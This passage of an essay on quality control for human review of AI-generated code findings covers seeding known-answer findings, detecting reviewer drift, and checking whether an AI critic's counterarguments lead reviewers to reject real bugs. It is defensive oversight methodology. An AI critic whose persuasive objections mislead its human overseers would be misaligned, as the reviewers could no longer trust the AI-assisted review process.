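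*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer questions should be the square root of the number of answers a person gives. A reviewer who judges 100 findings a month would get ten seeds. Six such reviewers would judge 60, of which 15 would be false if the seeds matched a queue with 75% precision. If they accepted 8 of the 15, their true rate of accepting false findings could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%, so the team has to combine several months of results before it can detect drift. It also needs a steady supply of new seeds, because people recognise repeated questions from a small pool.

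Seeding can itself change how people work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding displays with a known T made students miss fewer Ts in the ordinary ones. Further experiments suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find the same kind of target as the added displays contained.

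Reviewing code is very different from airport screening, but a team that seeds many false findings might similarly make its reviewers more suspicious, or alert only to the kinds of mistake it plants. The seeds should therefore contain about the same share of false findings as the live queue and cover the same kinds of bug. The screen should identify each seed as soon as the reviewer decides, as the airport machines do. This gives reviewers feedback and stops anyone from patching an invented bug.

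Before changing the critic's model or instructions, the team should run the new version on its saved seeds, including those the old critic refuted. It can then compare the two versions on how many false findings survive and how often strong objections appear beside true and false findings. If either measure changes much, the team should repeat the trial, at least on a small scale. Between trials, it can leave the counterargument off a random tenth of live findings to keep comparing reviews with and without it.

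Several signs should prompt a closer look:

- Reviewers do much better on seeds than on live findings whose truth emerges later. They have probably learned to recognise the seeds.
- They reject more true seeds than before although the critic hasn't changed, which suggests growing wariness.
- Their stated confidence rises but their accuracy on seeds doesn't.
- They open the code less often when an objection is long.
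- More of the findings they rejected turn out to be real bugs.

The last sign appears only if someone connects a later bug to the finding that predicted it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording the defects people find in AI-generated work, what kind of human review the work had received, and how long the defects took to find. If a customer receives two refunds in March, the team should be able to find the reviewer who rejected the double-refund finding in January and read the counterargument that reviewer was shown.
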